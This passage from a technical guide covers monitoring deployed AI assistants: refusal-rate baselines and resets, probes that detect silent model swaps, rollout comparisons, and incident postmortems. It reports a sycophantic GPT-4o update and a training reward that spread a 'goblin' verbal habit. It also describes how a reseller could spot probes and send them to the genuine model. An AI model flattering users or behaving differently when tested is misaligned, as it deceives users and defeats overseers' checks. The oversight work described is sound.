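If the estimated changepoint is too late, the operator loses a few hours of usable data, which hardly matters. If it is 24 hours too early, a one-week baseline contains a day of old data, and the lower limit falls from 7 to 5, which would make a later fall in refusals harder to detect.

The hours just before the alarm are also a biased sample, because the alarm occurs only when their counts are high. After a false alarm, they may average 15 refusals an hour although the true average is still 10. The new baseline should therefore begin after the alarm, not at the estimated changepoint. The first day of new data also helps show whether the change is real. An assistant with a 3% refusal rate refuses about 360 conversations a day, far more than the usual 240.

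Temporary changes can pass this test. A four-day sale that brings in unusual requests produces 96 high hourly counts, far more than any of the health-service rules require. Asking Regier's question, whether the new behaviour will continue, is more useful here than requiring more high counts, because staff know when the sale ends. If they don't know how long a cause will last, they can keep the old baseline, mark the affected hours and check again after a full week.

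*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automatic system with a waiting stage. When a detector reaches a warning level, the system starts storing new data separately. If enough detectors then reach the stricter alarm level, the system updates its models and starts new reference windows. If no alarm follows before a set expiry time, it clears the stored data and the warning. This protects against brief disturbances, but a change that outlasts the expiry time can still trigger an update, even if it is temporary or harmful.

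Repeated resets can hide a large change by dividing it into small ones. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, then to 3%, 3.5% and 4%, and staff accept each step because it is small. After four resets the rate has doubled, but nobody has compared 4% with 2%. The operator should therefore compare every proposed baseline with the first approved one as well as the latest. If resets come more often than every four weeks, the series never has a complete baseline. The operator should then look for a recurring cause, such as one customer's monthly batch of requests, and monitor it as a separate slice.

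### The record of a reset

Bahuleyan advises keeping the data from before and after a recalculation visible. NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend marking on the chart when staff introduced a change, which preserves a "memory of changes" and prevents staff from repeating measures that failed. One charting package for the health service breaks the limit lines at each reset so that readers notice it, according to its documentation, *Deviations from Excel defaults*. autospc's *Stable Shift Algorithm* re-establishes limits by rule and provides a log of its steps.

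A chart alone doesn't explain why somebody approved the new baseline. For the phone launch, a complete record could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Series and slice | Refusals per hour, all customers |
| Alarm and estimated changepoint | 12 May, 21:00 and 15:00 |
| Cause and evidence | New phone on sale since 12 May; unlocking requests now 1% of traffic |
| Judgement | Name of the person who read 100 of the new refusals and found them correct |
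| Old baseline | Limits 4 and 18, mean 10, from 1,000 hours; data or summary kept |
| New baseline | Starts 12 May, 21:00; provisional limits 6 and 26; final limits due 9 June |
| Distance from the first approved baseline | Refusal share up from 2% to 3%; first reset |
| Condition for going back | Refusals near 10 an hour for a full day |

Staff should also record the resets they reject. If the refund page disappears again, the next person on duty can look up the likely cause and how to fix it in the earlier entry.

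## Detecting unannounced model changes with fixed prompts

Suppose the assistant's refusals rise from 10 to 15 an hour again, but this time no new phone is on sale and nobody has changed the document collection. Either the supplier has changed the model without changing its version tag, or customers have started asking for different things. Probes can distinguish between these explanations. If the same questions get a different distribution of answers, customers can't be the cause.

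The operator can send probes by two routes. Direct probes go straight to the supplier's model, without the assistant's instructions or documents. Other probes pass through the whole assistant, as a customer's question would. After a shift in live traffic, the two results narrow the search:

| Direct probes | Probes through the assistant | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Customers' questions |
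| Unchanged | Changed | The operator's own instructions, documents and tools |
| Changed | Changed | The supplier's model or servers |
| Changed | Unchanged | The supplier's model or servers, though customers may notice little |

This is only a starting point, because a supplier might update its model on the same day that a retailer launches a phone.

### Why identical requests get different answers

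An operator can't simply check whether today's answer matches yesterday's. A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. At T = 1, the software draws the next token at random from these probabilities. As T approaches zero, it almost always picks the token with the highest score.

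The scores also fluctuate. Servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also reach different processors. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the first output token varied around steady averages. A probe therefore needs repeated samples and a statistical test, as a refusal count does.

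### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the answer itself, because a token's probability can fall from 60% to 55% without any visible change in the text. The method that Chauvin and colleagues developed works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x", request one token of output, and store the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
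2. Collect N responses from before the suspected change and N from after it.
3. Average each token's log probability within each group. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Compute S, the average absolute difference between the two groups' averages.
5. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and recompute S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the observed one.

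For n tokens, S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the old and new responses. If the averages for two tokens move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.62 and −1.05, S is 0.135. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value that large, the p-value is 0.3%.

A single token is usually enough because most modifications alter weights throughout the model. To test this, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 variants of five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained the models further on 1 to 512 conversations (fine-tuning), added random noise to the weights, or deleted some of the weights. They compared their method with a set of 100 algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers. The AUC in the table is the probability that a comparison with a changed model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself,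 and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores don't prove that log-probability tracking is better. The difference is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers deleted one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

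The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, so collecting ten new responses to compare with ten old ones takes ten hours. Collecting ten responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still negligible for the support assistant.

Access to log probabilities is a bigger obstacle than cost. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token probe more expensive.

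### How often services change

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm about every 20 hours, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

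| Provider | Changes found | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
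| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All providers | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

An endpoint changes about once every 14 months on average. The 37 changes affected 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower than 37.

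The researchers couldn't tell how many of the 37 were real, because they had no record of what the providers did. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The zeros are uncertain too, because the strict rule ignores small shifts, and comparing adjacent days misses gradual ones for the same reason that a rolling envelope does. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

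### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Most services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one token's score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of answers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and detecting this would take tens of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises from 50% to 88%, and about a dozen answers are enough.

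The paper proves a general version of this for small changes to the weights. As the temperature approaches zero, if the top tokens are tied, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could move. If one token leads, the ratio falls to zero in this limit because the model gives the same answer before and after the change. Exact ties occur in practice because computers round scores to limited precision, though in theory they should almost never occur.

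To find border inputs, the operator sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are tied, three attempts will produce both of them 75% of the time. On most commercial endpoints, a border input turned up within 1,500 requests. The operator then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as the reference, and each later check takes three answers per prompt. If an update breaks all five ties, the three answers to each prompt will be identical. While the ties hold, this happens by chance in one check out of 1,024, or about once every six weeks with hourly checks.

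In tests on variants of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for full hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, run at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The 23-day study of 53 endpoints counted a change only if the average distance from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' shares, so it is 0.5 if, for example, an endpoint that split evenly between two answers starts giving only one of them. The eight persistent changes are about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. However, eight changes in three weeks are too few for a reliable rate, and the two studies monitored different endpoints.

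Independent evidence supports one of the eight changes. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. An operator who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name. Two other changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar swaps, since Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version a few days earlier.

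A later search found at least one border input on only 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it generated. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin also describes an unexplained jump in behaviour between temperatures of exactly zero and just above zero. An operator should therefore use the same temperature for the reference and for every check.

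### Comparing whole answers

A one-token probe can reveal that a model has changed, but it can't show whether a service is running the model it advertises. That requires a trusted reference, such as the developer's published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers of about 50 tokens to 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token. If K is the average similarity between answers, the test statistic is

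K(reference, reference) + K(service, service) − 2K(reference, service).

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To look for changes over time, the operator can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference.

Many of the altered models in the experiments were *quantized*, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory and money. Others added watermarks, which are statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected the alteration in about three quarters of trials. This is compatible with its low AUC in the comparison by Chauvin and colleagues, because many of the changes in that comparison were far smaller than a typical quantization.

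In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Some differed as much as another model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and state that no audited company learned of the results before publication.

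*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service but requires the auditor to run a copy of the genuine model. The local copy produces 100 answers to each of 100 real user prompts. To score an answer, the auditor finds each token's position in the local model's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those positions. If the service's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.30. The ranks for the 100 prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the genuine model. A standard test for uniformity can detect a different model because its ranks bunch up.

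Zhu and colleagues simulated services that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantized model. Averaged over these shares, the rank test detected 4-bit versions of three models in 39% to 64% of trials, compared with 21% to 63% for Model Equality Testing. The rank test detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral in 5% of trials, no better than its false-alarm rate.

Comparing characters by position can mislead, as a test on a live service showed. Model Equality Testing, which compares characters this way, flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

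### Fingerprints of an endpoint

Several methods from 2026 summarise an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts as a *fingerprint*. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use 800 short requests for each fingerprint. They convert the first token of each answer into an embedding and compare the embeddings with those in a baseline fingerprint. A permutation test gives a p-value for each comparison, and the system accumulates the evidence over time, much as a betting monitor does. All comparisons share the same baseline, so a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance affects them all.

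The researchers tested this on their own server. They switched to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and an 8-bit model, and the next hourly fingerprint detected the change each time. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. They report no false alarms, but they don't give an average run length.

After each change, the system automatically adopts the latest fingerprint as its baseline. This is reasonable for an audit log but risky if the baseline serves as a standard of acceptable behaviour. In November 2025, the system detected a change at nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at the provider DeepInfra, so no baseline there lasted long. It detected no changes at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot.

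Other fingerprints are better suited to checking which model a reseller supplies. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models have strong and distinctive favourites. A full fingerprint cost $0.21. At the threshold where the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions are equal, both were 7.3%. That may be acceptable for a single audit, but an hourly check at the same threshold would raise a false alarm about every 14 hours. In 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the two providers' answers differed as much as those of different models.

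Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. With five such prompts and 250 requests, they detected most substitutions among 16 models for less than five cents per audit. However, for some models, changing the system prompt or a sampling setting could also trigger the test, even though the model was the same.

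Detection is harder when only some requests reach the new model, as in a gradual release. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the advertised model. When it answered 10% of requests, a 200-request test detected it 33% of the time with one set of prompts and 69% with another. Doubling the requests raised these rates to 62% and 93%. Detection also depends on the prompt. In one comparison of a 16-bit model with its 4-bit version, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a prompt with many plausible answers revealed the 4-bit version in 42% of queries, while a more predictable prompt revealed it in only 6%, close to the 5% false-alarm rate.

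### Access, cost and rebuilding

After a model change, border inputs need the most work because a broken tie can't reveal the next change, so the operator has to search for new border inputs. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work as one for another model. The search cost about half a cent per endpoint in the 23-day study. The old border inputs are worth keeping because their ties should return if the supplier restores the old model. The other methods can reuse their prompts and need only new reference data.

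The sensitivity figures below come from different experiments and don't form a ranking.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Reported sensitivity | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | AUC 0.915 on small changes | Collect new responses to "x" |
| Border inputs | Text, low temperature | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | AUC 0.9 on small changes | Find new prompts |
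| Model Equality Testing | Text and a reference sample | Under $1 per audit | 77% median power, mainly against quantization and watermarks | New reference sample |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 requests plus 10,000 local answers | 39% to 64% average power against 4-bit models | Local copy of the new model |
| Fingerprints by Leshin and colleagues | Text | 800 short requests | Four of five kinds of change found at the next check | New baseline fingerprint |
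| One-word answers by Bruckner | Text and a reference sample | $0.21 for a full fingerprint | 7.3% error rate in both directions | New reference fingerprint |
| Short-list choices by Miao and colleagues | Text and a reference sample | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | High detection rates for full substitutions | New reference fingerprint |

The support assistant's operator can sensibly track log-probabilities if the supplier allows it and use border inputs if not. Either method costs so little that the operator can run it on every model the assistant uses.

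### Harmless changes, missed changes and special treatment

The most sensitive probes also react to changes that customers would never notice. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In the log-probability study, one endpoint at Chutes began to return different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. Even large differences between answers are only a rough guide to quality. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap on programming tasks.

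A first-token probe can also miss a change that affects users. For example, a supplier could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might not change the first token. Direct probes also can't detect that a refund page is missing from the assistant's document collection. The operator therefore needs probes that resemble real work, such as 100 stored customer questions run through the whole assistant every day.

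These task probes are more informative if they include borderline cases. With 100 ordinary questions, a rise in the refusal share from 2% to 3% adds one refusal a day, which is too few to notice. Suppose instead that 50 of the questions are borderline requests that the assistant refuses about half the time. If an update raises that rate to 70%, daily refusals on these questions rise from 25 to 35, an increase of 2.8 standard deviations. A person can then read the ten or so additional refusals and judge whether they are correct, which can't be determined from a distance between distributions.

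Finally, a provider could recognise probes and treat them differently. A hundred identical requests for "x" are easy to spot, and a dishonest reseller could send them to the genuine model while customers get a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistencies could show up elsewhere and getting caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update. Bruckner recommends drawing new paraphrases of everyday questions for each audit. Zhu and colleagues use real user prompts for the same reason, but they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. If the operator suspects a reseller, stored customer questions with personal details removed are the hardest probes to single out, especially if they arrive at irregular times through the same account as live traffic.

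## Carrying the baseline across a model update

When the operator knows an update is coming, it can prepare the baselines beforehand. Suppose the support assistant moves to a new model on 2 June. Customers have complained that the assistant's answers skip steps, so the operator wants the average answer to grow from 220 tokens to 300. It wants the refusal share to stay the same.

### Before release

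In a *parallel run*, the operator sends the same stored messages to both versions, so differences between customers can't affect the comparison. Suppose the old version refuses 40 of a sample of 2,000 opening messages from the past six weeks, and the new one refuses 60. If these counts came from two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. A parallel run also shows which messages each version refused. Suppose both refuse the same 32, only the old version refuses another 8, and only the new one refuses another 28. If the versions were equally strict, either one would be equally likely to be the one refusing in each of the 36 disagreements, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time.

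Answers also vary from run to run, so the old version should answer the sample twice. Comparing its two runs shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed. The sample should include only opening messages, because customers wrote their later messages in reply to the old version's answers.

Before looking at the results, the operator should write down which series ought to move and by how much. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason for any shift afterwards. For the assistant, the list could look like this:

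| Series | Old version | Expected | Limit for any update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 220 tokens | 280 to 320 | 350 |
| Refusal share | 2.0% | No change | 2.5% |
| Customers who ask for a human | 6% | 5% to 6% | 6.5% |
| Errors on 200 questions with known answers | 8 | 8 or fewer | 12 |

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules of this kind for medical software that keeps learning after approval. Let mₖ be the score on measure k, with higher scores better, and let εₖ be the largest acceptable loss, called the non-inferiority margin. A new version f′ may replace f if

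mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one k.

The operator must show with a statistical test that the new version raises refusals by less than half a percentage point. This requirement matters most when the sample is small. Suppose the operator tests only 300 messages so that staff can read every pair of answers, and refusals rise from 6 to 9. The requirement would block this update, whereas a rule that blocks only statistically significant increases would approve it. The stricter rule also needs a larger sample to approve harmless updates. With 2,000 messages, an update that leaves the refusal rate unchanged would pass about 80% of the time if, by chance, each version refused an average of 8 messages that the other answered.

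Suppose the assistant's operator used the small sample and the lenient rule, and the release goes ahead.

### During a gradual rollout

At first, a randomly chosen 10% of customers get the new version, and each customer stays on the same version throughout. The operator keeps a separate baseline for each version and monitors the difference between their refusal shares. Suppose a phone launch adds one percentage point to both shares, raising the old version's from 2% to 3% and the new version's from 3% to 4%. The difference between the versions is still one point, but an operator who compared the new version with the old version's baseline from last week would attribute a two-point increase to the update.

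How quickly this difference becomes clear depends on how many customers have the new version. The table shows when a rise from 2% to 3% reaches three standard errors, assuming conversations are independent.

| Customers on the new version | New-version conversations a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 15 days |
| 10% | 1,200 | 39 hours |
| 50% | 6,000 | 14 hours |

These times assume a single comparison at the end. Checking every hour against the same limit would raise more false alarms, so the operator should feed the hourly differences into a CUSUM or a betting monitor.

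The two versions also have to be compared hour by hour. Suppose the new version gets 10% of traffic on Monday and 50% on Tuesday, and a sale on Tuesday doubles refusals from 2% to 4% on both versions. Combining the two days gives a refusal rate of 3.7% for the new version and 2.7% for the old one, although they behave identically, because the new version handled a larger share of its conversations on Tuesday. Comparing the versions within each hour and then averaging the differences removes this error.

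Random assignment is essential because if the first users are volunteers or all come from one country, differences between the customers will also affect the comparison. Comparing the versions also can't detect a fault that affects both, such as a missing refund page, so monitoring against the old version's baseline has to continue.

### Resetting only the expected series

Suppose the operator moves everyone to the new version after one day at 10%, when the difference in refusals is only 2.3 standard errors. Answers now average 300 tokens, and refusals average 15 an hour.

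The lengths of individual answers from the old version had a standard deviation of 150 tokens, so the hourly average usually stayed between 204 and 236. Every hourly average is now above that range. The new average is within the 280 to 320 tokens written down in advance, and staff who read a sample find that the extra length consists of useful steps, so the operator resets this baseline. If the standard deviation has risen to 180 tokens, the new limits for the hourly average are about 281 and 319.

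Nobody expected the rise in refusals, so that series keeps its old envelope of 4 to 18, and the CUSUM raises an alarm after about seven hours. Staff should first check the measurement, since longer answers may contain more caveats that a classifier mislabels as refusals. If the refusals are real and unjustified, the operator can change the instructions or return to the old model, then compare refusals with the old baseline to see whether that worked.

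Resetting every baseline on 2 June would have given refusals an envelope of about 7 to 25, with the new average of 15 well inside it. Such a reset can happen without anyone choosing it. Monitoring software that groups a series by version tag may start learning each new group from scratch, as New Relic's does. The software then never compares the new version with the old one, so version-specific baselines are safe only if someone also sets up that comparison.

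### When customers adapt to the new version

An update changes a model's answers at once, but users' prompts may change later, as people learn what the new version does well or badly. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). They gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts each to reproduce a target image with a randomly assigned image generator. People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those using the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

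The same method can separate the two effects in the assistant. Let r(model, messages) be the refusal share when a given model answers a given set of messages. The total change is then

[r(new, May) − r(old, May)] + [r(new, June) − r(new, May)].

The first bracket is the effect of the model and the second the effect of the changed messages. Suppose the share of messages refused rises from 2% to 3% on 2 June, then falls to 2.6% around 9 June because returning customers have learned to include their order number. The new model still refuses 3% of May's messages, so the model effect is +1.0 percentage points and the message effect is −0.4 percentage points.

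Without the replay, an operator might mistake the drop for a partial repair or search for a second cause. The operator can test whether the update caused the new wording by leaving a random 5% of customers on the old version for a few weeks. If only customers on the new version start including order numbers, the update caused both changepoints, and the log should list them together. If both groups do, the cause is something else, perhaps a new contact form.

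Participants in the image experiment adapted within 25 minutes, but they were working on one task for a bonus. Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed how people phrased requests in WildChat, the public chat collection, after removing the content of the requests, in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. Users generally settled into a few habitual phrasings within three to five sessions. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing changed clearly between their last GPT-3.5 sessions and their first GPT-4 sessions, by about as much as a new user's early attempts differ from one another.

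These people chose when to switch, and the comparison across models covers a longer period than the one within GPT-3.5, so other changes may have contributed. Adaptation depends on how often people return. A business customer may adapt within days, but someone who contacts support twice a year has hardly any chance to. Messages may therefore shift gradually, so the operator should treat the new baselines as provisional until message length and topic shares level off.

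### Many small updates

Even if each update passes its test, small changes can add up, just as they can through repeated baseline resets. In one of their simulations, Feng and colleagues allowed a loss of five percentage points in either sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. If all of them passed, 16 updates would lower each measure by ten points, twice the permitted loss. In the simulation, a policy that compared each version only with its predecessor ended up with a version that was significantly worse on both measures. Drug researchers call this accumulation of small losses "bio-creep".

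Comparing only with the first version isn't enough either. In another simulation, proposed versions improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and better. A policy that compared them only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, since the software could lose all its gains and still match the original. Comparing with the predecessor gave the best performance on average here. Feng and colleagues recommend testing against every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a period. They prove that this works for a constant patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such guarantees fail when the data change over time, as a support assistant's usually do. Suppliers also retire old models, so the operator should store each approved version's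 answers to a fixed set of messages while that version is still available.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a drift of this kind in the company's own models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time, but the increase after GPT-5.4 was larger.

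A breakdown by slice then pointed to the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. A training reward for that personality had favoured answers with such creatures, and the habit had spread to the model's other answers. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more. Tracking "goblin" against a fixed reference from before GPT-5.1 would have shown the whole rise, but nobody would have thought to track that word, which is a reason to also run a broad test over many word frequencies.

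### What the companies' monitoring missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

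OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. The update did well in evaluations on stored questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The user trial relied partly on the same ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal problems with them.

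The faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 came from the servers, while the models stayed the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes requests that went to the wrong servers, a setting that inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most likely token. The misrouting began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

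Tests on small groups of users, benchmarks and safety evaluations all missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports began in early August but looked like normal variation until late in the month. When they spiked on 29 August, staff didn't connect this with the load change made that day. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault, Anthropic's status-page entry *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found all the causes.

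Overall figures can hide a fault in a small group of servers, just as they can hide one customer's faulty setting. If users gave a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 4% of misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall thumbs-down rate only from 2% to 2.016%. A provider therefore needs to tag each record with the server group and serving software as well as the model version.

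In spring 2026, users again reported a decline, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, to reduce waiting times.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
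- On 16 April, it added instructions to keep answers short, which together with other prompt changes made the code worse.

The third change resembles the assistant's update in reverse, since it was intended to change length but also caused an unplanned loss elsewhere. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Staff later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of those evaluations showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes affected different slices at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

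A fixed set of test questions might not have caught the first change. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that runs the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day. LiveNerf sets the effort level explicitly, so it can't detect a change in the default that users get. Tests meant to detect such a change have to use the default settings.

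The table compares the faults. Where a company didn't publish a detection date, it gives the time to repair.

| Fault | Start | Traffic affected | Time to detection or repair | Revealing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Full release from 25 April | Detected in 3 days | Early usage, user feedback |
| Claude: misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at worst | Investigation after about 3 weeks, fix after 30 days | User reports |
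| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Share not published | Repaired in 8 days | Investigation that followed user reports |
| Claude: compiler fault | 25–26 August 2025 | Share not published | Change withdrawn after about 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | The same investigation, further user reports |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Most users, who kept the default | Reversed after 34 days | User reports |
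| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour | Repaired in 15 days | User reports |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | Share not published | Reversed after 4 days | Broader evaluation, prompted by user reports |
| GPT-5 series: goblins | By November 2025 | Two thirds of mentions in 2.5% of responses | Cause found about 4 months after the first count | User complaints, word counts |

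User reports appear in almost every row, partly because of which incidents become public. A company has little reason to publish a long account of a fault that its monitoring caught within an hour, so the table can't show how often monitoring works.

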